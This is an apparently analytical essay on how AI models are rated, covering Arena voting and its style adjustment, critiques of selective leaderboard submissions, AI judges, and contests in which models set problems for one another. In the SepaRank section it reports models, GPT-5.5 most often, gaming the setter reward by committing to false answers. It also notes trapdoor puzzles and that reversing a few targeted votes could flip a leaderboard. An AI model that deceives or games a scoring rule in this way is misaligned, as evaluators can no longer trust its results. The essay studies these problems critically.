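With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question, and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. "Level 3 in knowledge" would then mean the same thing no matter which models exist.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues take success rates from existing studies, including the PISA and TIMSS school tests, and ask language models to estimate the success rate of the whole world's population, given a description of the people who took the test. To check the method, they gave the models results from one subgroup and asked for the success rate of the full sample.

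On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own rates were off by about 7. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own rates, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse there. Extrapolating from a test's participants to everyone on Earth is also a much larger step than the one tested here.

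The levels do not yet seem comparable across abilities. The base that best fitted the estimates was about 32 for the volume of material in a question, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. Only about one person in 33,000 would answer a level 3 question correctly if the difficulty lay in volume, but about one in 130 would if it lay in knowledge. For comprehension, a base near 1 means that people do about equally well at every level, so the levels hardly measure difficulty.

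A reliable version would give the zero and the unit a meaning that doesn't depend on the pool of models. It would still produce 18 numbers and leave open how to weight them. It would also have a ceiling, because a question that nobody could answer has no level. With a base of 10, a question that only one of eight billion people could answer is at level 9.9.

### When every question is solved

A model that answers everything correctly has no finite ability in the Rasch model, for the same reason that an undefeated player has no finite rating. Two such models can't be compared, because no question separates them.

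The comparison becomes unreliable well before that point. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and two models are rated 800 and 900 points above all of them. On average, the first makes about 5 mistakes and the second about 3. The weaker model would make fewer mistakes than the stronger one about one time in six.

Errors in the answer key put an artificial ceiling on a model's rating. If 10 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every sound question scores 98%. A fit that doesn't allow for such errors rates that model 676 points above the questions, however capable it really is.

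Models can also get better at fixed questions without improving generally, if developers train them specifically for those questions. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences of that size, so the result neither establishes such training nor rules it out.

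The usual remedy is to add harder benchmarks, but this has to happen while some models score well away from both 0% and 100% on the old benchmark and the new one. Otherwise, the link between the two will be weak. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models score near zero on them. Someone also has to write the harder questions, and models may increasingly do that work.

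## What do ratings from judged answers measure?

When a judge picks the better of two answers, nobody has to write an answer key, and people can ask whatever they like. A rating built from these verdicts records which answers the judges chose, and inferring what the models can do from that rating requires a further argument.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known collection of judged contests belongs to Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Votes are blind, meaning the site names the two models only after the user has voted (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Votes made with the names showing don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

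Public models usually have equal chances of appearing in a battle. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that every battle includes at least one public model, and that at least 20% of battles are between two of them. Older models have far more votes than new ones, so the fit gives more weight to votes from pairings that meet less often. If one pairing has met 100 times and another 1,000 times, a vote in the first counts ten times as much. Arena says this keeps its scores unbiased however it samples the models, which is true if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Otherwise, the scores depend on how often each pair meets, and the weights only determine which set of frequencies the scores reflect.

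Arena also discards some votes before fitting. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a cap on repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and a filter that removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name. Since September 2025, another filter has removed users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

The remaining votes go into a Bradley-Terry fit. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, announced the switch to this method from Elo's updating rule. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls purely cosmetic. With strengths measured in powers of ten, this gives the chess scale.

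On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models and 9,241,799 votes. The last column below follows from the scores.

| Rank | Model and effort setting | Score | Leader's chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (max) | 1,512 | 52.2% |
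| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | 1,504 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1,503 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1,501 | 53.7% |

The top ten were similarly close in mid-October. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported scores from 1,494 to 1,525. That 31-point gap also corresponds to a win rate of about 54% for first place against tenth.

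Each score has a 95% confidence interval. For a model that mostly faces opponents of similar strength, the half-width should be about 680 points divided by the square root of its number of votes. That is 10 points for 4,273 votes, which matches the ±10 that Arena gave its leader shortly before the table above. Arena uses the intervals to work out each model's rank spread, the best and worst rank it could have. The model in tenth place scored 1,497 ± 5 and had a rank spread of 4th to 21st. Its best possible rank was 4th because only three models had intervals entirely above its own.

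These intervals cover only random variation in which votes came in. They don't account for changes in who votes or what they ask, which make scores from different years hard to compare. Votes involving retired models stay in the fit, so a chain of battles links the models of 2023 to those of 2026, but earlier users judged the older battles on the prompts of that time. In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. Prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

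### Adjusting for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. In simplified form, with one style feature, the model becomes

log-odds of A beating B = r_A − r_B + β × (style of A − style of B)

where r is the adjusted rating and β measures how strongly the feature sways voters. Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points. If A's answers are typically longer, and the extra length alone would win 60% of votes between otherwise equal models, length accounts for 70 of those points. A's adjusted lead is 30 points.

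The fit estimates β by comparing votes on the same pair of models as the difference in length varies. If A does better against B on prompts where its answer is unusually long, the fit attributes the improvement to length. But a longer answer may have won because it contained more useful material, and then the adjustment removes credit A deserved. The adjustment also can't correct for features that nobody measured, such as a flattering tone.

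The adjustment can lower a model's rank by many places when scores are close. On a version of the text board without it, Arena placed a Xiaomi model 11th with 1,491 points. The highest Xiaomi model on the adjusted board was 31st with 1,480. The boards date from different days, so other changes may explain part of the difference. Near the top, a gap of 11 points can mean a difference of 20 places. Arena found that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and in August 2025 it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit for its search board.

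### What voters prefer and what they can check

It is safest to read an Arena score as a measure of what the site's users prefer on the prompts they submit. On this reading, a pleasant but wrong answer that wins the vote should raise the model's score. This suits a company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot.

A score can also reflect correctness, but only as far as voters can check it. Suppose A answers 90% of questions correctly and B answers 60%. Only A is right 36% of the time, only B is right 6% of the time, and otherwise both are right or both are wrong. If voters always recognise a correct answer, and choose at random when both are right or both are wrong, they choose A 65% of the time, which gives it a lead of 108 points. If voters can check only a quarter of the answers and choose at random on the rest, A wins 53.75% of votes and leads by 26 points. That is the same as the gap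 between first and tenth in the table above, even though B makes four times as many mistakes as A.

Unchecked votes needn't be random either. If B wins 60% of them because of its manner, it leads by 26 points despite being wrong far more often. The style adjustment would correct this only if that manner consisted of length and formatting.

To treat the score as a measure of what a model can do, we therefore need evidence that voters recognise good work or reward qualities that correlate with it. The case for doing so is weak for the current top ten and stronger for models hundreds of points apart, because the higher-rated one is then probably better in most ways that people notice.

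### Different boards, different orders

If voters' ability to check answers matters, models should be easier to tell apart when checking is easy. Arena's web-development board is a useful comparison because voters can open two websites and try them. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* says that doing well takes the skills needed to produce an appealing application that works as the user intended.

In mid-October, according to ITHome, the top ten entries on the web-development board spanned 139 points, which means the first would be expected to beat the tenth about 69% of the time. The top ten spanned 31 points on the text board and 22 in its coding category. The wider spread for web development fits the idea that voters judge a working website more reliably than a page of text or code. But models may also differ more in how well they build websites, and more of the web-development entries ran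 at maximum effort.

The order changes as well. These four models appeared on all four boards under the same name and setting:

| Model | Text | Coding | Web development | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1st | 1st | 9th | 7th |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 16th | 10th | 14th | 16th |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 22nd | 29th | 11th | 22nd |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 26th | 11th | 19th | 18th |

Some of these differences are noise. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's coding score had an interval of ±18 points, wide enough to cover most of the top 30. Gemini 4 Argon's fall on the web-development board is too large to be noise, since it trailed the leader by 135 points and both scores had intervals of ±15. The agent board ranks models by signals from real working sessions, such as whether users download the files a model produces or express disapproval, rather than by a Bradley-Terry rating. Scores can't be compared across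 boards, since each board has its own pool and zero point.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, rates them on professional work by having an AI judge choose between two models' finished documents. The tasks come from GDPval, a collection that OpenAI built with experienced workers from 44 occupations. These tasks are closer to paid work than most chats are. But a spreadsheet can look professional and still contain an error that takes an accountant an hour to find, so these ratings also depend on what the judge can check.

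### The best of many private variants

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the best-known criticism of the site. The 2025 critique reported that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the best score. It counted 27 that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. It warned that companies could use the extra data to fit their models to the site. It also said that Arena had retired many models without notice, which made the rankings less reliable.

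Testing many variants and publishing only the highest score inflates that score, even if all the variants are equally good. With 1,000 votes each, their scores have a standard error of about 11 points. A company that tests 27 variants can expect the highest score to be two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. Adding 22 points to the tenth-place score in the November table would move that model to second. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this selection, because it is calculated as if the company had tested only the published variant. About half the time, the whole interval would lie above the true score.

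Real variants differ in their true ratings, so selecting the highest scorer also favors better ones. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer of 27 variants scores about 30 points above their average. Roughly 13 of those points reflect a higher true rating, and 16 are luck. A higher true rating means that Arena's voters like the model's answers more, but the model may or may not be more capable.

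LMArena replied that any company may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. This answers the charge of favouritism but not the statistical objection, because a company that picks its published score from more variants still gains a larger advantage. LMArena also said, correctly, that scores of 1,069 and 1,054 for the same model were within each other's intervals. However, a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from such differences between identical models.

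LMArena defends private testing as a way for the public to influence which models companies release, and Arena still allows it. A company may test several anonymous variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant before release. But once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if it is based on votes cast before the release, until enough new votes arrive. This works well for correcting the part of the score due to luck, provided the old votes then count for little. If 1,000 selected votes stay in a pool with 4,000 new ones, about 4 of the 22 extra points remain.

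Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. The inequality in data is harder to remove. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave sampling new and leading models more often as an example of a permitted adjustment. Another version, apparently later, omits the example. Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, so a company that tests more variants gets more data. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to the laboratories it ranks.

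### How many votes decide first place

Small errors in the votes can also change the ranking. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest change to the data that would put a different contestant first. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two contestants' ratings, changed the most influential votes, and fitted the ratings again.

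| Data | Results | Removals needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena subset, 64 models | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Adding nine votes to the Chatbot Arena subset was also enough to change the leader, even when the model already rated higher won every added vote. The leader therefore changed because of which models were paired. The work builds on Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that removing a few votes can change the top ranks, and on Min and colleagues (2025), who studied attackers adding votes.

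The search picks votes one at a time and doesn't guarantee the smallest number. The 179 removals for WebDev Arena are probably more than necessary, because 12 reversals were enough there, and reversing one vote usually has about the same effect as removing two.

That changing three votes out of 57,477 could reorder the top two models mostly shows that they were nearly tied. A model in that dataset took part in about 1,800 votes on average. Reversing three votes between two such models changes their gap by about 2 points, while the standard error of the gap is about 12, so their original order was not reliable. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the intervals to separate, so that the new order would look statistically secure, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. In several datasets that was still less than 5% of the votes.

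Random changes hardly affected the rankings, so the danger is someone choosing which votes to change. Shortly before the November table, Arena's leader was 4 points ahead and had 4,273 votes. By the same arithmetic, ignoring Arena's weights, reversing about 25 of those votes would have erased its lead. An attacker would first have to work out which anonymous model was which, and Arena's filters make that harder.

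### AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people and can compare thousands of answers in an hour, but they are inconsistent in their own ways. One problem is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the pair. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of similar answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times for only 65% of the pairs.

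Putting the answers in random order stops the bias from favouring either model, but the bias still shrinks the gaps between ratings. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 75% of the time. If model A is 100 points better than model B, the judge picks A 84% of the time when A comes first and 37% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 76 points. This is the same shrinkage as in Rao and Kupper's threshold model.

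Adding a position term to the fit recovers the full 100 points. Ratings from human votes need this correction too. In the battles that Arena creates from ordinary chats, voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now includes a term for each bias.

A judge can also contradict itself across pairs. It may prefer A to B because A is more thorough, B to C because B is more accurate, and C to A because C is shorter. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found such cycles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with a single baseline, and the ranking depended on the baseline. Comparing all the models with each other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The improvement is small, and the correlation measures agreement with human voters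 rather than correctness.

### Judges with different scales

Judges may agree on the order of the models but differ in how sharply they distinguish them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each AI judge a sensitivity γ:

log-odds that judge k prefers A to B = γ_k × (s_A − s_B)

The scores s are the same for every judge. A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, and the fit gives its verdicts little influence. This is the same idea as giving each test question its own slope. Suppose one judge has a γ of 2 and another a γ of 0.5, and each judges half the contests:

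| Gap on the common scale | Sharper judge | Blunter judge | Pooled win rate | Gap implied by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174 points | 88% | 62% | 75% | 192 points |
| 347 points | 98% | 73% | 86% | 310 points |

Each judge's verdicts fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the pooled verdicts don't. Two neighbouring gaps of 192 points should add up to 385, but the pooled win rate across both gaps corresponds to only 310.

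In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary fit's 95% intervals contained the true scores too rarely. More comparisons made this worse, because the intervals shrank around the wrong values. The judge-aware model's intervals contained the true scores close to 95% of the time. The simulated judges followed that model exactly, which favoured it, but Xu and colleagues also report that it agreed better with human preferences on several public benchmarks.

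Xu and colleagues point out that a judge's sensitivity, γ, shows how strongly the judge responds to the ranking found by the fit. It doesn't measure whether the judge is right. If four out of five judges favour long answers, the common scale will partly measure length, and the fifth judge, who ignores length, will look unreliable.

When judges want different things, no set of sensitivities can put their ratings on one scale. Suppose programmers rate A 100 points above B and writers rate B 100 points above A. If each group casts half the votes, the pooled ratings are equal, although neither group considers the models equal. If programmers cast 70% of the votes, A leads by 39 points. A change in the mix of voters would therefore shift the ratings as if the models had changed.

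Evaluators can check for this by fitting scores separately for each judge or group of judges and plotting one set against another. If the points lie on a rising straight line, apart from noise, the judges differ only in sensitivity, and one scale is enough. If the points follow a rising curve, the judges agree on the order of the models but not on the distances between them. If the order differs by more than noise can explain, the pooled score is an average over different scales, weighted by how many votes each judge or group cast. Arena's separate rankings for eight occupational fields, such as software and law, allow part of this comparison, but they group votes by prompt rather than by voter.

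## Can models be rated by the problems they set one another?

Fixed questions can't distinguish between models once every model solves them, and in judged contests, models get credit only for what the judge notices. If models write problems with checkable answers for one another, a contest might avoid both limits. A stronger model should be able to write harder problems, so the test should get harder as the models improve.

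Mathematicians once tested each other by exchanging problems. In 1535, Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) and *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) test language models in the same way.

### Puzzles that check their own answers

In The Token Games, a puzzle is a short Python function that returns True or False, and a solution is any input that makes it return True. Running the function checks an answer, so the game needs no judge. A duel has 14 rounds, in which two models take turns as setter and solver:

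1. The setter writes a puzzle and a sample solution. If the sample is wrong, the solver gets a point.
2. If the sample works, the solver tries the puzzle. If it fails, the setter gets a point.
3. If the solver succeeds, nobody scores.

The model with more points wins the duel. Both models see the earlier puzzles and results, so a setter can adjust the difficulty.

Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels between 18 models for about $2,350. They fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results of the duels, with Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed at 1000. These are some of the results:

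| Model | Rating | Valid puzzles solved | Own puzzles that beat the opponent | Own puzzles with a wrong sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1746 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1337 | 88.2% | 28.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1311 | 85.7% | 33.8% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1000 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (low effort) | 739 | 89.3% | 9.5% | 66.4% |
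| GPT-4o | 135 | 20.8% | 0.1% | 74.8% |

GPT-5.5 at low effort solved more puzzles than Haiku and more often beat opponents with its own puzzles, yet its rating is 261 points lower. Two-thirds of its puzzles came with a wrong sample solution, and each gave the opponent a point. It lost its duels by 2.4 points on average, while Haiku broke even by writing easy puzzles that it could solve. The rating therefore depends on caution as well as reasoning.

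The puzzles got harder during a duel. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 74% in the last. A setter's success depended little on the particular opponents it faced. When models outside the duels attempted the puzzles in three other runs, their results ranked the setters in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. These outside solvers solved 23% of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles and 96% of Haiku's.

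### Mathematics problems with two ratings

In MathDuels, each of 19 models wrote 30 problems, and every other model tried to solve them. An author first wrote itself a prompt, then wrote a problem from it, and then made the problem harder. In a test with four strong authors, solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the authors wrote them directly and 25.0% wrong when the authors used all three steps.

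If any solver's answer differed from the author's, GPT-5.4, as verifier, decided whether the problem was sound and which answer was right. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems. The other 559, with 18 attempts each, gave 10,062 results.

Xu, Jin and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, which treats each problem as an opponent. An AI model's solver rating is its fitted ability, its author rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of the two.

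| Model | Solver rating | Author rating | Overall rating | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1st |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 2nd |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 3rd |
| Grok 4.20 (high) | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 12th |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 19th |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote much harder problems. Grok 4.20 was seventh as a solver and last as an author. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was last as a solver but eighth as an author.

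The author ratings are less reliable than they look. About 39% of the problems were solved by every solver, and such problems have no finite difficulty, just as an undefeated player has no finite rating. The fit assigns them a finite difficulty by penalising extreme values. If a weaker penalty placed them 400 points lower, the average author rating would fall by about 156 points, and authors with more of these problems would fall further.

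To find out whether the test gets harder as models improve, Xu, Jin and colleagues examined the problems written by the two newest strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Of these problems, 27.6% went unsolved by at least one of three earlier leaders, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the other 17 models. This is encouraging, but it covers only one step from older models to newer ones. It is also unclear which problems the 27.6% describes, because the paper gives the two models' total as 275, while two models writing 30 problems each would have produced only 60.

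The verifier could also limit how hard the test can get. If a problem is too hard for GPT-5.4 to check, GPT-5.4 may reject a sound problem or choose a wrong answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the checks on 414 problems, the two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. But two verifiers that each rejected 2% of problems at random would agree about 96% of the time. The two models' 99.4% agreement on the right answer is better evidence that the checks are reliable. They were also the two top-rated contestants, though, and their agreement doesn't show what would happen with problems too hard for both.

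### What can be compared across roles

Setting problems and solving them are related but separate abilities. Across the 19 models in MathDuels, solver and author ratings had a correlation of about 0.6. In The Token Games, the rank correlation between success in the two roles was 0.81.

A simple two-role model gives each contestant a solving strength and a setting strength. The log-odds that B solves A's problem, converted to Elo points, are B's solving strength minus A's setting strength. Take three models:

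| Model | Solving | Setting | Solves A's problems | Solves B's problems | Solves C's problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | – | 76% | 81% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 76% | – | 70% |
| C | 100 | 50 | 64% | 50% | – |

A solves more of C's problems than B does, which puts A 100 points ahead as a solver. C solves fewer of B's problems than of A's, which puts B 100 points ahead as a setter. Without C, we couldn't tell these differences apart, because A and B each solve 76% of the other's problems, as they would if they were equal in both roles.

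Suppose every solver gets extra time, worth 200 points. A still leads B by 100 points in solving and trails by 100 in setting. But A's solving strength goes from 300 points above its setting strength to 500 points above. We can therefore use the results to compare two solvers or two setters, but not to decide whether A is better at solving than at setting, because that depends on how much time and help the rules allow each role.

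Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them, partly because GPT-5.5 solved nearly every puzzle but beat its opponents with only 38% of its own. This is weak evidence, because a setter with a valid puzzle wins exactly when the solver fails. Solvers succeeded on 77% of valid puzzles, so the setters necessarily failed on those. If solvers had less time, setting would look easier. Setters' wrong sample solutions, which spoiled 28% of all puzzles, are better evidence of a weakness in setting, since a model can avoid them by writing a puzzle it can solve.

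Combining the solving and setting ratings into one requires deciding how much weight each gets. With equal weights, A and B tie in the example. A leads by 20 points if solving counts for 60%, and B leads by the same margin if setting does. Equal weights have a natural interpretation, because they put A ahead of B exactly when A has better odds on B's problems than B has on A's. But someone who only wants a model to answer questions has little reason to give setting half the weight. In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro if solving counted for more than about 74%.

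When the solver and author ratings in MathDuels are weighted equally, differences in solving affect the overall rating about one and a half times as much as differences in writing problems, because the solver ratings have a standard deviation of 241 points and the author ratings 158. Publishing both ratings lets readers choose weights that suit their own purpose.

### Secrets and trapdoors

A setter can beat an equally capable opponent by using information the opponent doesn't have. For example, no amount of reasoning will answer "What number am I thinking of?" Requiring the setter to write down the number in advance prevents it from changing the answer, but doesn't make the question fair.

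A trapdoor problem is easy to construct but hard to solve without knowing how it was made. For example, a setter can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. Multiplying them is quick, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor a large enough product in a reasonable time. The rules of The Token Games allow this puzzle because the setter has a correct solution and Python can check it. A model that knows this trick could beat an equally able one that doesn't.

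Puzzles somewhat like trapdoors appeared in The Token Games. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with a six-line puzzle that required finding a divisor of a large number. The intended divisor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a well-known prime, so a solver might have guessed it. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, which scrambles an input in a way that is hard to reverse. The outside solvers don't help detect trapdoors, because none of them can solve a good one.

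A better check had each model retry its own puzzles without its notes. Based on the published totals, models overall solved about 77% of their own puzzles that their opponents had failed to solve. GPT-5.4 also solved 77%, and GPT-5.5 solved 93%. Most wins therefore didn't depend on the notes, but up to a quarter of GPT-5.4's may have. Even a second success isn't conclusive, since a model might choose the same hidden number twice.

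### Rewarding disagreement among solvers

In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose changing the reward. In their method, SepaRank, a setter writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several solvers then each report a probability that the answer is yes. The setter gets a higher reward when those probabilities differ more. Each solver loses the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, so a solver that always reports 50% loses 0.25 per question.

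According to *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, a newsletter summary of the paper, the setter's reward is four times the variance of the reported probabilities. Here is how that works with five solvers:

| Question | Reported probabilities of yes | Setter's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the answer | 0.95 from all five | 0 |
| A secret coin flip | 0.5 from all five | 0 |
| Three solvers can work it out | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.24 |
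| A secret coin flip, with one overconfident solver | 0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 |

A question about a secret earns nothing if all the solvers recognise that they can't know the answer. The same is true of a trapdoor question, such as whether the smaller of a huge number's two prime factors ends in 3. Sensible solvers will all give a probability of about 25%, because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often.

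The protection fails if some solvers are overconfident, as in the last row. In the trial of SepaRank, GPT-4o mini chose the wrong side 40% of the time while remaining confident. Its average loss was 0.388, worse than if it had always answered 50%.

Solvers can also disagree for reasons other than ability. One setter in the trial asked whether the solver's player name was on a list, a question whose true answer depends on the solver. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), a study of questions that people can answer but computers can't, uses disagreement among skilled people as a warning that a question may be ambiguous. SepaRank would instead reward the setter for that ambiguity.

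Setters could also increase disagreement by joining many small questions into one. If one solver gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, their chances of getting all 50 steps right are 61% and 8%. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a post by Han and colleagues, argues that this may be a legitimate way to make a problem harder, and says that no model tried it. But joining questions this way makes the gap between two solvers depend on the length of the questions, just as Elo gaps depend on the length of a match.

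### What happened in the SepaRank trial

The trial had 11 models and ten games of 20 rounds, with panels of five solvers. In one version the setters wrote Python programs that returned 0 or 1, and in the other they asked questions in ordinary language. Each model's score gave equal weight to setting and solving, after adjusting both for their average and spread in each round. The scores therefore depend on which models take part, and differences between them don't correspond to win probabilities as differences between Elo ratings do.

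GPT-5.5 came first, GPT-5.4 second and GPT-4o mini last. For the program version, the newsletter summary gives scores (with 95% intervals) of 12.9 ± 1.5 for GPT-5.5, 9.7 ± 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 ± 2.8 for third-placed Qwen 3.7 Max. In the question version, many neighbouring models, including the top two, were statistically indistinguishable. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are wide because they could afford only a few games. They also ran the models with little or no reasoning, which they suspect explains the poor results of Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

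The trial also revealed a serious problem with commitments. A setter could write a program that returned 1 but commit to 0, and the solvers' scores depended on the commitment. Solvers that worked out the program's output would then report a high probability of 1 unless they expected a false commitment. About 13% of program commitments were false. They earned 2.4 times as much reward on average as honest ones and accounted for roughly a quarter of all the reward for setting. GPT-5.5, the top-scoring model, made the most false commitments, and sometimes used the same kind of program with an honest commitment one time and a false one the next.

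In principle, solvers should respond to an unpredictable setter by answering 50%, which would remove its reward. Qwen 3.7 Max did this when Han and colleagues let the models reason at length and see who had set each question. The method aims partly to test how well models predict each other's behaviour, but a rating that includes this skill doesn't measure reasoning alone. For programs, a simple remedy is to run the program and score solvers against its actual output. Questions in ordinary language can't be checked this way, and they are the ones for which the method was supposed to remove the need for a judge.

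Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem. It committed honestly 97.5% of the time and explained its programs in comments, which probably helped the solvers agree and lowered its score. Being clear and honest is a disadvantage in this game, though it would help in most ordinary work.

### Can existing benchmarks validate the new ratings?

The teams behind The Token Games and SepaRank compared their ratings with existing benchmarks. For The Token Games, the rank correlations look high across all the models with available scores. They are much lower among its own top five, as one can calculate from the published results:

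| Benchmark | 13 to 17 models (95% interval) | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.69 (0.26 to 0.91) | 0.10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual patterns) | 0.84 (0.50 to 0.97) | 0.30 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.90) | −0.20 |
| TextQuests (text adventures) | 0.77 (0.31 to 0.96) | 0.40 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.77 (0.42 to 0.93) | 0.21 |

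Five models are too few to establish that the ratings disagree among the strongest models. But the correlations are high mostly because both kinds of test separate GPT-4o from much stronger models. Henniger and Poesia also say that all 15 correlations they tested remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but their table shows five that do not.

The correlations for SepaRank have the same weakness. Its scores correlate at 0.94 with an average of benchmarks, at 0.95 with WinoGrande (an old test of common sense) and at 0.86 with GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). WinoGrande and GSM8K no longer separate the best models well, so a high correlation with them is weak evidence that the method can rank those models.

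The Token Games rates GPT-5.4 301 points above GPT-5.5, which means it should win 85% of their duels, but GPT-5.5 scores higher on four of the five benchmarks. Henniger and Poesia take the large gap as a sign that their test separates top models more sharply. The gap is unlikely to be noise, since the order of the two models was the same in 97% of resamples, but it might reflect a talent for puzzles that are hard to reverse rather than better reasoning. Correlations with the old benchmarks can't settle this, because they support the new rating only where it agrees with those benchmarks.

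The textbook chapter *Design*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, warns that a benchmark that reliably ranks typical models may fail for a model built to score highly on it. A rating meant to outlast today's benchmarks must work for models unlike those used to validate it. Existing benchmarks can show that a new rating method fails, for example if it ranks GPT-4o above GPT-5.5, but passing that test is only a first step in validating it.

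Evaluators can check the ratings without an outside benchmark by entering the same model at high and low reasoning effort. The Token Games includes two such pairs and MathDuels four, and in all six the high-effort version has the higher rating. Evaluators can repeat this check with every new generation of models, but it tests the order of the ratings more than the distances between them. In The Token Games, extra effort raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating by 235 points and that of GPT-5.5, whose low-effort version wrote many invalid puzzles, by 706. A more demanding check would be to publish predictions from the ratings before anyone has run the models on a new set of difficult tasks, and then see whether the ratings predict the results better than the old benchmarks do.

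## Does a rating hold against an opponent that adapts?

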